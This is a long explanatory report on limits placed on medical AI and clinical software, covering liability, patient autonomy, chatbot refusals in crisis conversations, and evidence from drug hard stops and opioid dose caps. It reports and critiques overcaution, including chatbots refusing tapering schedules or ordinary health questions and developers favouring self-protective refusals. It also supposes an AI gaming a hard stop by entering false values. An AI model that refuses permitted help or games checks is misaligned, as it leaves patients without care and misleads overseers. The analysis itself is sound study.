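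AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that disagreeing with an AI that has correctly found a bleed or a cancer can make a radiologist seem more liable, while jurors may be more forgiving if the AI missed it too. How a hospital organises the work can also affect liability. In a mock-jury study described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Participants sided with the injured patient less often when the radiologist had used the AI in a double reading of the scan than in a single reading.

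Hospitals and developers can be liable as well. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and patients may also be able to sue it directly for choosing or supervising an AI badly. If a patient died because a hard stop had delayed a drug, the hospital that installed the stop would be a more natural defendant than the doctor who tried to order it. Developers are better protected. A lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) said that many of their contracts require a physician to sign off on the AI's recommendations and include broad disclaimers.

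In California, a defendant may not argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously. *CA AB2575*, which was vetoed, would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. They can still try that argument. It is most plausible when a limit applies only to the AI's advice, because the clinician was free to do something else, and much weaker when a hard stop gave the clinician no way to override the software.

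## Limits on the AI and the patient's autonomy

A doctor who disagrees with a limit on an AI can usually still prescribe a treatment the AI may not recommend, but a patient usually needs someone else's agreement to get it. She also may not know the treatment exists unless someone tells her.

### Consent, refusal and demand

In medical ethics, autonomy is a patient's right to make her own decisions about her body and care. Doctors respect it mainly through informed consent. Before treating her, they explain the treatment, its risks and the reasonable alternatives, and she agrees without pressure. She also needs capacity, the ability to understand the information, weigh it and communicate a decision. In informed refusal, she understands what is likely to happen without the treatment and still declines it.

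A competent adult may refuse almost any treatment, even one that keeps her alive. The main exception is compulsory psychiatric treatment. In 2002 the English High Court ruled that Ms B, a woman paralysed from the neck down, had the right to have her ventilator switched off, although her doctors had declined to do it.

A patient's right to refuse treatment does not give her a right to demand it. A doctor need not prescribe antibiotics for a cold or perform an operation that she expects to do more harm than good. An AI therefore need not recommend a particular drug just because the patient wants it. But the patient is entitled to hear about the reasonable alternatives, because agreeing to one treatment means little if nobody has told her about the others.

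Limits can affect that claim in three ways. Suppose a patient with scarring acne asks an app what could help:

- **Withholding information.** The app suggests a cream and never mentions isotretinoin.
- **Withholding a recommendation.** The app explains that dermatologists use isotretinoin for severe acne, and adds that it cannot judge whether the drug would suit her.
- **Requiring a referral.** The app has to tell her to see a dermatologist, whatever else it tells her.

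Withholding information does the most damage to autonomy, because the patient cannot ask anyone else about a drug she has never heard of. The law in several countries, including England and Canada, gives doctors a narrow "therapeutic privilege" to withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient, but courts have rarely upheld it. A rule that forbids an AI to mention a drug to anyone is much broader, because it applies without anyone considering whether the information would harm the particular patient.

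The duty to inform also depends on the AI's role. Patients who get prescriptions through an app are consenting to treatment, so the app's developer should make sure they hear about the alternatives. This reason doesn't apply to a general chatbot that declines to discuss acne at all, because it offers no treatment that would require consent.

### When a limit is paternalistic

Paternalism means restricting a person's choices for her own good. Whether a limit is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. If a developer stops its AI from suggesting doses because the AI often gets them wrong, the developer is withholding a faulty product and has made no judgement about the patient. If the AI would get the dose right but the developer fears patients will misuse the answer, the limit is paternalistic, though it may still be justified. Few people would object, for example, to an AI that won't tell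 a suicidal user how many tablets are fatal. Some limits also protect third parties. A ban on recommending isotretinoin is partly meant to protect children whom the drug could harm before birth.

OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that harmful requests put empowering the user in direct conflict with preventing harm. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to respect people's right to take risks with their own lives, and warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

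### The access argument

Defenders of limits can argue that a limited AI takes nothing away from anyone, because the patient can still see a doctor, who can examine her and may recommend what the AI cannot. This is true for many people. Medindia's *Why Over 66 Million Americans Use AI for Healthcare* reports, from West Health and Gallup survey data, that 59% of Americans who use AI for health purposes research their symptoms with it before seeing a doctor.

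Others have no doctor to see. TechTarget's *Are AI chatbots exposing healthcare's patient engagement limits?* cites estimates that 100 million Americans lack a usual source of care and that the average wait for an appointment is 31 days. In the survey that Medindia reports, 32% of lower-income users had used AI because they could not afford a doctor, compared with 2% of high-income users. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician, argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that most Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing". A commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), likewise attributes much of the reliance on chatbots to poor access to care.

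That is a good reason to estimate separately how much benefit people without a doctor lose from a limit, but it does not show that the AI's advice is good. Such a patient gains more from correct advice and has nobody to notice a mistake, so both the lost benefit (B) and the harm (H) in the earlier formula are larger for her. About 11% of the users in the survey said AI had given them medical advice they believed was unsafe.

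A person whom one chatbot turns away is rarely left with nothing, because they can ask another chatbot, a pharmacist or a search engine, though some of these are worse than a careful answer from the first chatbot. Whoever sets a limit can weaken the argument that it reduces access to care by ensuring that blocked cases reach a clinician, as the Utah pilots do. Telling people to see their doctor does not ensure this, because some have no doctor.

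People on both sides have money at stake. Zikry works for Counsel Health, which sells AI-assisted care, though the article also calls for independent evidence of safety before such systems launch. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, fears that AI refills will lead to AI-ordered tests, and the association's members could lose work to AI. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, an opinion piece that quotes Whyte, relies partly on Doctronic's own account of its accuracy.

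AI developers profit from wider use, but limits can also protect them from lawsuits. Gringras (2026), whose *IatroBench* tests what language models leave out of medical answers, compares this with defensive medicine. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialities, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests. A developer may similarly prefer a refusal that protects the company to an answer that would help the patient.

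### Refusing blood

Suppose a woman who needs a hip replacement refuses blood products on religious grounds and asks an AI how else her doctors could manage the bleeding. They might give her iron beforehand, use drugs that reduce bleeding, or collect her own blood during the operation and return it to her, which some people who refuse transfusions accept.

A rule that makes the AI recommend a transfusion whenever a patient's blood count falls below a set level would suit most patients, but a woman who has refused blood would keep receiving the same recommendation. If the rule also blocked the alternatives as inferior, she would know less about her options because she had used her right to refuse. The AI should tell her plainly that she could die without blood, and then discuss the alternatives. The rule could include an exception for patients with a recorded refusal.

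A ban on advising her to go ahead with the operation would do much less harm. She has a surgeon and an anaesthetist, who know how much blood she is likely to lose.

### Asking about an unproven drug

A man dying of cancer who asks about a drug tested only in mice has no right to receive it. Even the American "right to try" law, which covers drugs that have passed the first phase of human testing, does not require manufacturers to supply them.

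A ban on recommending the drug is easy to defend, because nobody knows whether it works in people. A recommendation could also weaken the patient's autonomy by implying evidence that does not exist. He might spend his savings on the drug or delay hospice care because the AI recommended it.

A ban on discussing the drug would be a mistake. The patient has already heard of it, and if the AI says nothing, he may get the rest of his information from whoever is selling it. The AI can explain what the mouse studies found, how often such results fail in people, how to look for a clinical trial, and what he might give up by pursuing the drug.

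### Cutting a dose alone

A woman who has taken opioids for years loses her doctor and decides to reduce the dose herself. (Some patients are in this position because a dose limit led their doctor to stop prescribing.) If she cuts too fast, she may have severe withdrawal and pain. If she later goes back to her old dose, it could kill her, because her body is no longer used to it.

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar dilemma, in which a user asks an AI for a schedule to taper off an antidepressant. The AI can withhold the schedule, explain the dangers and suggest low-cost ways to see a psychiatrist. Or it can give a standard schedule with warnings, although it cannot check her history or her other drugs. If it gives her nothing to act on, she may stop abruptly, which is more dangerous than a guided reduction.

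Gringras tested a case like this with alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if a long-term user stops suddenly. The user had ten days of pills left. Their psychiatrist had retired, the wait for a new one was six weeks, and their family doctor would not prescribe the drug. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a tapering schedule in all five graded replies. When the same case came from a psychiatrist, it gave one every time. Gringras argues that withholding detail from patients assumes they will get it from a clinician, and that some will not get it at all.

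The refusals were better than they first appear. All five warned against stopping suddenly, listed signs of an emergency and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. All five replies to the psychiatrist also warned that a ten-day reduction was unsafe or had no evidence behind it. A schedule that fitted the user's supply would therefore have been too fast, and above all she needed more pills. Two physicians who scored a later refusal of the same request found no harmful omission, although their scoring rules gave credit for any workable referral.

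For the woman on opioids, a ban on individual tapering schedules could be reasonable if it still let the AI give general advice. The AI could tell her not to stop suddenly, to make small reductions with time between them, and never to return to her old dose after a break. It could also list the symptoms that need urgent care and the kinds of clinic that might prescribe for her. If she has tried all those clinics and will taper on her own anyway, a published schedule for slow reduction is probably safer than one she invents.

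### Wanting to talk and getting a crisis number

A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may want to talk but not to call anyone. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for their paper *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject.

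Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, but they differed widely in how long they continued after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. How long a chatbot kept recommending help was a poor guide to how often it asked about the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models rarely suggested outside help again after a refusal, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply.

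When a patient refuses treatment, a good doctor asks why and checks that she understands the risk. The chatbots seldom did anything similar. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, 173 (2%) asked what was stopping her. The reason matters because a user who fears the police will come to her door needs a different answer from one who has no privacy to make a call.

Nepal and colleagues do not know how persistent a chatbot should be, and their scripted user never explained or softened a refusal. They also tested the models without the instructions and safety filters that companies may add to their apps. Most of the models offered to keep talking, but a filter can replace a whole reply with a prepared message, as Lyu and colleagues' guardrail does. Their crisis rule does not require replacing the whole reply, so a developer could add the crisis number and keep the rest of a safe reply.

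*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals can themselves cause psychological harm by leaving distressed people isolated. Better wording may help, as *PsychoSafe* (2026) found that refusals based on psychological principles scored higher for quality. But it also warns that a warm refusal can make software seem a more competent therapist than it is. State laws also limit how far a chatbot may replace a therapist. In *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, Ruder (2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

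### How users and professionals experience refusals

In August 2025, Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 53 Americans about refusals by chatbots for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), of whom 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

In the survey, participants read descriptions of refusals taken from news reports and Reddit, and rated the psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07, about neutral, and users gave 3.64. Combined, the two groups expected long-term effects (4.07) to be better than short-term ones (3.49).

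Interviewees explained some of the harm. One man mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He felt watched and misunderstood. Others described shame, betrayal or the loss of a friend. A disabled woman found it hurtful to be advised to take a walk outside. She also avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared for her privacy and knew a call could bring the police. One professional worried that a depressed person would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

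Some users also saw benefits in referrals. One was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. Although a bare phone number might feel like being hung up on, the professionals generally supported referrals because they considered a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis too unpredictable.

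Participants suggested changes at each stage of a conversation:

- Before any refusal, the chatbot should explain what it can and cannot do.
- If a message is ambiguous, it should ask what the user means. It should also judge risk in steps, as clinicians do when they ask about a plan, intent and access to means.
- When it refuses, it should blame its own limitations and not the user. One user proposed a "listening mode", in which she could keep writing while the AI held back its usual replies.
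- A referral should suit the person's location and circumstances, and offer a choice, such as between calling and texting.
- Afterwards, the chatbot should check whether the user reached anyone.

The study cannot show how common these harms are. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support, the participants were volunteers, and online accounts of refusals are mostly negative. The study also did not test whether any of the proposed changes helps. A follow-up message, for example, might encourage some users to call a clinic but make others feel watched.

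### Telling patients that a limit exists

Patients should know about any limit that could affect their choices. Telling them takes little effort, and without that information they cannot decide whether to look elsewhere. A gentle change of subject may be kinder at first, but it hides the limit. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred blunt refusals because she could at least tell that she had triggered a rule.

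Disclosure rules often don't require companies to tell patients what an AI is barred from recommending. European Union rules now require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to Daily Baltic's *Patients trust AI health advice but expect doctors to take responsibility* (2026). A patient can know that without knowing that the chatbot is not allowed to mention certain drugs. Anthropic's constitution comes closer to what patients need. It lets a business that builds on Claude restrict its topics, but Claude should still be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, and should always give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

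One professional in the study compared good disclosure to the label on a medicine, which lists the side effects. Another pointed out that therapists tell new clients when they would have to break confidentiality. A long list of limits would probably go unread, as most terms of service do. A short notice at the beginning, and a specific one whenever a limit blocks an answer, would be more useful. The specific notice can omit details that would help someone get around a rule about lethal doses.

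### Letting patients waive a limit

A limit that patients can waive is not absolute, which raises the question of which limits they should be unable to waive. The case for allowing waivers is that competent adults may take risks with their own health. They can leave hospital against medical advice, so it seems odd that they cannot accept the risk of reading an AI's opinion.

A patient's right to refuse treatment does not include a right to make a developer provide advice. The validity of a patient's waiver of a limit also depends on how well she understands the risk. A doctor can ask her to explain the risk in her own words, while an app may record only a click. That click may not establish who the user is, how old she is or whether she is able to decide. A patient also cannot waive a limit on behalf of other people, such as those whom antibiotic resistance would harm.

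Required referrals are the best candidates for a waiver. Someone who wants to complain about a bad week can hear a suggestion to see a therapist and decline it, much as she could decline treatment. Anthropic lets users turn off suggestions of professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk, but no user or business can lift the absolute prohibitions in its constitution.

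It is harder to decide whether patients should be able to waive limits on recommendations. If the AI's advice about a drug is unreliable, a patient who is warned that it is wrong one time in 50 still cannot know whether it is wrong about her. A developer could reasonably refuse to let her waive the limit on that advice and still let her read general information about the drug. Developers should seldom restrict accurate information that endangers only the adult who asks for it, so patients should seldom need a waiver to read it.

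### Children and people in crisis

These arguments assume an adult with capacity. Young children cannot give informed consent, so their parents usually decide for them, within limits. Courts often allow doctors to give a child a life-saving transfusion that the parents have refused. Teenagers can make some medical decisions themselves, depending on their maturity and the local law.

A child should not be able to waive a safety limit, and stricter limits are easier to justify for children than for adults. OpenAI's *updating model spec with teen protections* calls for extra care with under-18s on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous substances. It also calls for the model to set clear expectations and not be condescending, so a teenager should still learn that a limit exists.

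Such rules depend on knowing the user's age. In January 2026, families settled five lawsuits over suicides and severe mental health crises among teenagers who had used chatbots. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that the families alleged the systems had no verified age checks, no clinical escalation and no way to notify parents. But age checks collect personal data from adults too, and a teenager whose parents are abusing her may stay silent if the chatbot might tell them. A developer could notify parents only in cases of immediate danger and send other cases to a trained person.

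A crisis changes the answer differently, because it may be brief. Severe distress can take away a person's capacity to weigh a decision, but many distressed people keep that capacity, and a chatbot cannot reliably tell who still has it. Suspending a waiver is reasonable when there are signs of immediate danger, even if the user agreed to it calmly the week before. The chatbot must then show the crisis number, whether or not the user wants it. The user may still decline to call, and the chatbot can ask why.

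## Evidence from hard stops and fixed dose limits in prescribing

Researchers have studied hard stops and opioid dose caps for longer, and in far more real patients, than any limit on AI. But these limits bind doctors and nurses, so only some of the findings apply to software.

When a rule withholds a drug that a patient needs, the effect on the patient is the same whether the rule stopped a doctor or an AI. Studies of hard stops can therefore help to show how often rules block the wrong cases and what happens to those patients. They are less useful for predicting how an AI will behave when it is blocked. A busy doctor may forget to follow up a blocked order, dismiss a warning after seeing many others, or enter false information to get past a block. A developer can program an AI to send every blocked case to a pharmacist, and the AI won't be distracted from doing so. But a doctor who has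 examined the patient may see that the rule is wrong and challenge it, while an AI may have only the information in the record.

### A block on warfarin with an antibiotic

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens the blood-thinning effect of warfarin, so patients who take both are more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Prescribing software already warned about it, but doctors saw so many warnings that they tended to ignore them.

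In August 2006 Strom's team began a randomised trial of a stronger measure at two Philadelphia hospitals. It assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups and analysed 1,971 of them, nearly all doctors in training. In one group, anyone who ordered either drug for a patient already on the other saw a message that the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the block by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist.

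The team called this a "nearly" hard stop. The pneumonia exception depended on a fact that the clinician reported and the software did not check. Every other case required a third party.

The trial compared two ways of involving a pharmacist. Prescribers who met the block had to call a pharmacist to get the order through. The control group received the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination but the prescriber could still continue with the order.

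The clinicians placed 8,826 orders for the two drugs, which led to 342 separate alerts. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

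After adjustment, the odds that a clinician would reorder the drug were about one-eighth as high with the block as without it. Few software warnings have had so large an effect on prescribing. Even with the block, clinicians reordered the drug in 83 cases, more than two in five. Of those, 78 were for warfarin, probably because patients who need a blood thinner often have no easy substitute.

### Four delayed treatments

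The university's ethics board at first rejected the study because its members thought the block would so obviously work that leaving the control group without it would be unethical. They eventually allowed the trial on condition that somebody monitored it for harm. The monitoring found that four patients in the group with the block had not received a drug they needed. The trial ended on February 13, 2007, about a month early.

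Two of the four patients were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a medical blog post that draws on the full paper, reports that one patient started the antibiotic three days late, although the hospital's infection specialists had recommended the drug, and the other never started it. It also gives the warfarin delays as one day and three days.

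Accounts differ on whether this counts as harm. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed. The trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, gives "four adverse events encountered" as the reason for stopping, and Strom told HealthExec that the block had caused harm. These statements are compatible if "harm" sometimes means an injury and sometimes a dangerous lapse in care, such as three days without an antibiotic, even if the patient recovers. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought missing the antibiotic was riskier for these patients than taking both drugs. He noted that the antibiotic is the best drug available for some serious infections.

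The trial's main measure would have counted all these delays as successes, because a doctor who reorders an antibiotic three days later has not reordered it within ten minutes. The measure also counts some good care as failure. According to the blog post, a hospital can give both drugs safely if it tests the patient's clotting often, so a doctor who reordered warfarin and arranged daily tests may have made the right choice. After the trial, about 300 patients a year were still receiving both drugs at the university's hospitals, sometimes for good reasons.

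Nobody compared how often patients in the two groups bled, so the trial cannot show whether the block did more good than harm. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped roughly 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111, so the block stopped about 85 more. The monitors found four treatment delays, or about one for every 21 of those 85 orders. If a serious bleed is as bad as a delayed treatment, the block was worthwhile only if more than one in 21 of those orders would have led to a bleed. If a bleed is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to one in 210. Both thresholds are uncertain, because the monitors found only four delays and may have missed others.

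Strom thought the delays probably happened because clinicians got distracted before calling the pharmacy, and that a simpler procedure might prevent some of them. An AI could pass the case to the pharmacy itself, so distraction would be much less of a problem. The pharmacy would still have to answer promptly, and a prescriber who hears nothing may assume someone else has dealt with the order.

The hospitals abandoned the block, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. Strom would reserve hard stops for situations in which there is no alternative, giving the example of an order for isotretinoin for a pregnant woman. A rule against that order has almost no true exceptions, whereas the warfarin rule had some that its designers foresaw, such as preventing pneumonia, and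 others that they did not.

### A softer alert from the same team

The team also tested a weaker measure, a custom alert that clinicians had to answer before continuing. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues assigned 1,963 clinicians either to this alert or to the passive warning that came with the software. The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007 and covered orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also raise the risk of bleeding.

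Clinicians who received the custom alert, which required an answer, dropped the order after 114 of 464 alerts (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) for those who saw the passive warning. The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The study found no sign that requiring an answer helped, but the interval includes both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm.

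The two trials together suggest that forcing a doctor to respond achieves nothing, while forcing a doctor to call a colleague achieves a great deal. This is probably close to the truth, but the trials involved different drugs, and their control groups received different safeguards. Clinicians dropped the order more often after a passive warning about painkillers (28%) than after a pharmacist's call about the antibiotic (13.5%). The likelier reason is that a doctor can easily replace ibuprofen with another painkiller, not that a warning on a screen is more persuasive than a pharmacist.

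A soft rule might work on an AI even where a soft stop has failed on doctors. Doctors ignore warnings partly because they see so many, and software doesn't get tired of them. The danger with an AI is that it gives a warning too little weight in a particular case. But the clinicians who receive its referrals can still get tired. If an AI sends a pharmacist 50 queries a day and 48 are pointless, the pharmacist may start approving them without reading them.

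### Reviews of hard stops

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that looked at how hospitals delivered care, such as how many unnecessary scans they ordered, found an improvement. Half of the studies that measured patients' health found a benefit.

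Some hard stops had substantial benefits. Injured patients at one hospital had fewer blood clots in their veins after it introduced a hard stop, and another hospital recorded fewer allergic reactions to drugs. Both hard stops guarded against dangers that clinicians agreed on but sometimes overlooked.

Only four of the studies compared a hard stop directly with a soft one. The hard stop worked better in three. In the fourth, which reminded staff to renew orders for physically restraining patients, the two worked equally well, and both were better than no alert. One comparison measured a result beyond the clinician's immediate response, and found that a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved more money than a soft one. No study compared how often patients came to harm under the two kinds of alert, so the evidence favoring hard stops is mostly that people find them harder to bypass.

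Of ten studies that asked users for their views, three found that users disliked the hard stops and looked for ways around them. At one hospital, clinicians had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They avoided the template, and the purpose was recorded no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false values to stay below the threshold for the block. In a third, doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory answers. Where staff accepted hard stops, the hospitals had usually involved them in the design and corrected faults quickly. One study attributed its alert's success to how rarely it appeared.

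An AI that developers have rewarded for completing tasks might learn to record whichever value lets an order through, even though it has no reason of its own to avoid a tedious template. Developers should therefore look for unusual clusters of values just below a limit, as the researchers did with human users.

### From better prescribing to better health

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a broader review by Bell and colleagues, covers alerts of every strength. Of its 69 studies, 58 (84%) found that alerts improved prescribing. Most of these alerts interrupted the prescriber without blocking the order.

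Better-designed studies found improvements less often. Eight of 13 randomised trials found an improvement (62%), compared with 50 of 56 non-randomised studies (89%) that compared prescribing before and after an alert or tracked it over time. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies accounted for seasonal changes, which matter for drugs such as antibiotics, and only two of the 13 trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join.

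The results also varied with the type of alert. Checks that a dose was within its normal range improved prescribing in six of seven studies, and checks for a recorded allergy did so in all four. Alerts about drug interactions helped in five of ten, and alerts about drugs that might not suit the patient's condition helped in four of eight. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because a dose or an allergy is usually a plain fact in the record, whereas many interactions are dangerous only for some patients. A limit on AI will probably also block fewer cases it shouldn't if software can apply it correctly from one or two recorded facts.

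Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients. Seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls, shorter stays in intensive care or less kidney damage. One found harm. After a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics around heart surgery, doctors prescribed less, as intended, but surgical infections rose, though the hospital's researchers considered the rate acceptable.

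Bell and colleagues warn against assuming that better prescribing leads to better health, but they also write that their results suggest it does. The warning is safer to rely on, because seven favourable studies out of 69 are weak evidence for a general claim, and researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

Other reviews show the same gap. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* examined studies in primary and long-term care. Many counted errors or recorded how clinicians responded to alerts, but only two counted deaths and only two counted hospital admissions. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderate-strength evidence that such software reduces errors and low-strength evidence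 that it prevents injuries from drugs. It could not estimate the net benefit because most studies measured either benefits or harms, in different hospitals. It also excluded alerts that cover only one drug, which include many of the strictest limits.

A change in prescribing errors is easier to detect than a change in injuries because injuries are rarer. If one wrong prescription in 50 injures somebody, a hospital that prevents 100 wrong prescriptions will prevent about two injuries, too few to distinguish from chance. Detecting the difference would require data from many hospitals or many years. Researchers therefore have good reasons to measure prescribing, as long as they have independent evidence that the prescriptions they discourage are harmful and also look for patients who went without something they needed.

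### Safeguards for weekly methotrexate

Blocking daily methotrexate for arthritis meets the first of these conditions, because daily use has killed patients. No large trial has tested the hard stop that ISMP recommends, but softer measures against the same error have been evaluated in Europe.

In 2019 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that existing warnings about methotrexate were inadequate. EMA's *PRAC recommends new measures to avoid dosing errors with methotrexate* lists restrictions on who may prescribe the drug, more prominent warnings on the packaging, educational material, and blister packs in place of bottles. Patients would also receive a card reminding them to take the drug once a week. Apart from the restrictions on prescribers, nearly all of these measures depended on someone reading the information provided.

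For *Impact of EU label changes for medicinal products containing methotrexate for weekly administration*, Lysen, Karimi and Toussi (2022) surveyed 151 prescribers, 150 pharmacists and 150 patients in France, Germany, Greece, Poland and Sweden. They tested whether people had noticed and understood the measures, and asked only prescribers and pharmacists whether they followed them. To pass overall, a prescriber or pharmacist had to give the desired answer to every question on awareness and behaviour and to at least 80% of those on knowledge. The measures would count as effective if 80% of each group passed.

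They fell far short, with only 7.3% of prescribers, 0.7% of pharmacists and 0.7% of patients passing. About a quarter of the pharmacists knew that the patient card existed and where to find it. Fewer than half the prescribers said they explained both the dosing and the signs of an overdose. Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, called the impact of the measures "modest at best" in *Weekly methotrexate* (2025), an article on an evaluation that EMA had commissioned from a private company.

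The pass mark was strict, and Lysen and colleagues call their thresholds "purely arbitrary". Of the prescribers, 95% understood the drug's risks, but no more than 24% answered correctly when asked whether a daily dose could cause an overdose in inflammatory disease, or when asked whether patients could divide the weekly dose. It is unlikely that so many prescribers understood the risks but not the danger of daily dosing, so some of the questions may have confused them. Older advice that allowed divided doses may also explain the errors on that question. Only 2.8% of the prescribers invited completed the survey, and those who did were probably better informed than the rest.

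A more basic limitation is that the survey did not count overdoses and had no results from before 2019 for comparison. The measures could have prevented some deaths even if few people could describe them, since a patient may take the right number of tablets from a well-designed blister pack without reading the box. The survey does show that many people will miss a safeguard that depends on their noticing a card or a letter. That is a reason to try a block, though it does not show that a block would work.

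### How opioid thresholds became limits

Opioid dose limits have affected far more people than any of these alerts, and they began as advice. In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline by Dowell, Haegerich and Chou for primary care doctors who treat chronic pain. It measured doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which convert a dose of any opioid into the dose of morphine with a similar effect. Taking 60 mg of oxycodone a day is 90 MME.

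The guideline asked doctors to reassess the benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 MME a day or more. It told them to avoid raising a dose to 90 MME or more, or to "carefully justify" doing so. Doctors therefore needed a stronger reason to prescribe 90 MME, but the guideline did not prohibit it. This advice applied to dose increases. For patients already above 90 MME, the guideline suggested that doctors offer to review the treatment and reduce the dose for those who agreed. It did not apply to cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care.

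The thresholds came from studies in which patients on higher doses overdosed more often. Compared with patients on less than 20 MME a day, those on 50 to 99 MME had between 1.9 and 4.6 times the risk, depending on the study. The risk rose with dose but did not jump at any particular level. The studies were observational. Doctors give higher doses to patients in worse pain, who are more likely to be depressed or to take sedatives, so the dose may not account for the whole difference.

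Insurers and legislators needed a rule they could enforce, and a numerical limit is much easier to enforce than a requirement for careful justification. In early 2018 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, proposed that Medicare drug insurers block prescriptions that took a patient to 90 MME a day. After doctors and patients objected, it adopted a weaker version for 2019, under which the pharmacist had to consult the prescriber at 90 MME and could then release the drug. Insurers could also choose to add a firmer block at 200 MME or above.

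States went further. In April 2016, Maine passed a law capping most patients at 100 MME a day, with exceptions including cancer and palliative care. Patients already taking more had until the following year to come down to the limit. Many other states, including North Carolina, limited the length of a first prescription. One administrator interviewed for *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* believed that, with alerts in the software, doctors "cannot prescribe for more than that", but prescribers in the same study described some alerts that only asked them to tick a box confirming compliance.

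The limits turned the guideline's advice to doctors into a condition of payment or a legal duty. In places, they also turned its threshold for raising doses into a ceiling on doses that patients had taken for years. The guideline had allowed doctors to justify going over the threshold, but the limits replaced this with a list of exemptions, which did not cover everyone who had a good reason for an exception.

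Bohnert, Guy and Losby (2018), in *Opioid Prescribing in the United States Before and After the CDC's 2016 Opioid Guideline*, found that the monthly rate of prescriptions for 90 MME or more was already falling before March 2016 and then fell about twice as fast. Deaths from opioid overdose still nearly doubled, from about 42,000 in 2016 to about 80,000 in 2021. Illegally made fentanyl caused most of that increase, so the figures do not show that the limits failed. But because deaths can rise while prescribing falls, a fall in prescribing is not enough to prove that a limit saved lives.

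### What happened when doses fell

To comply with a ceiling, doctors had to reduce the doses of patients above it. Several large studies followed people whose doses fell or whose prescriptions ended.

*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) used insurance records for 113,618 patients who had taken at least 50 MME a day for a year. After a dose reduction of 15% or more, patients went to hospital for an overdose or withdrawal 9.3 times per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 times without a reduction. For mental health crises, including suicide attempts, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3.

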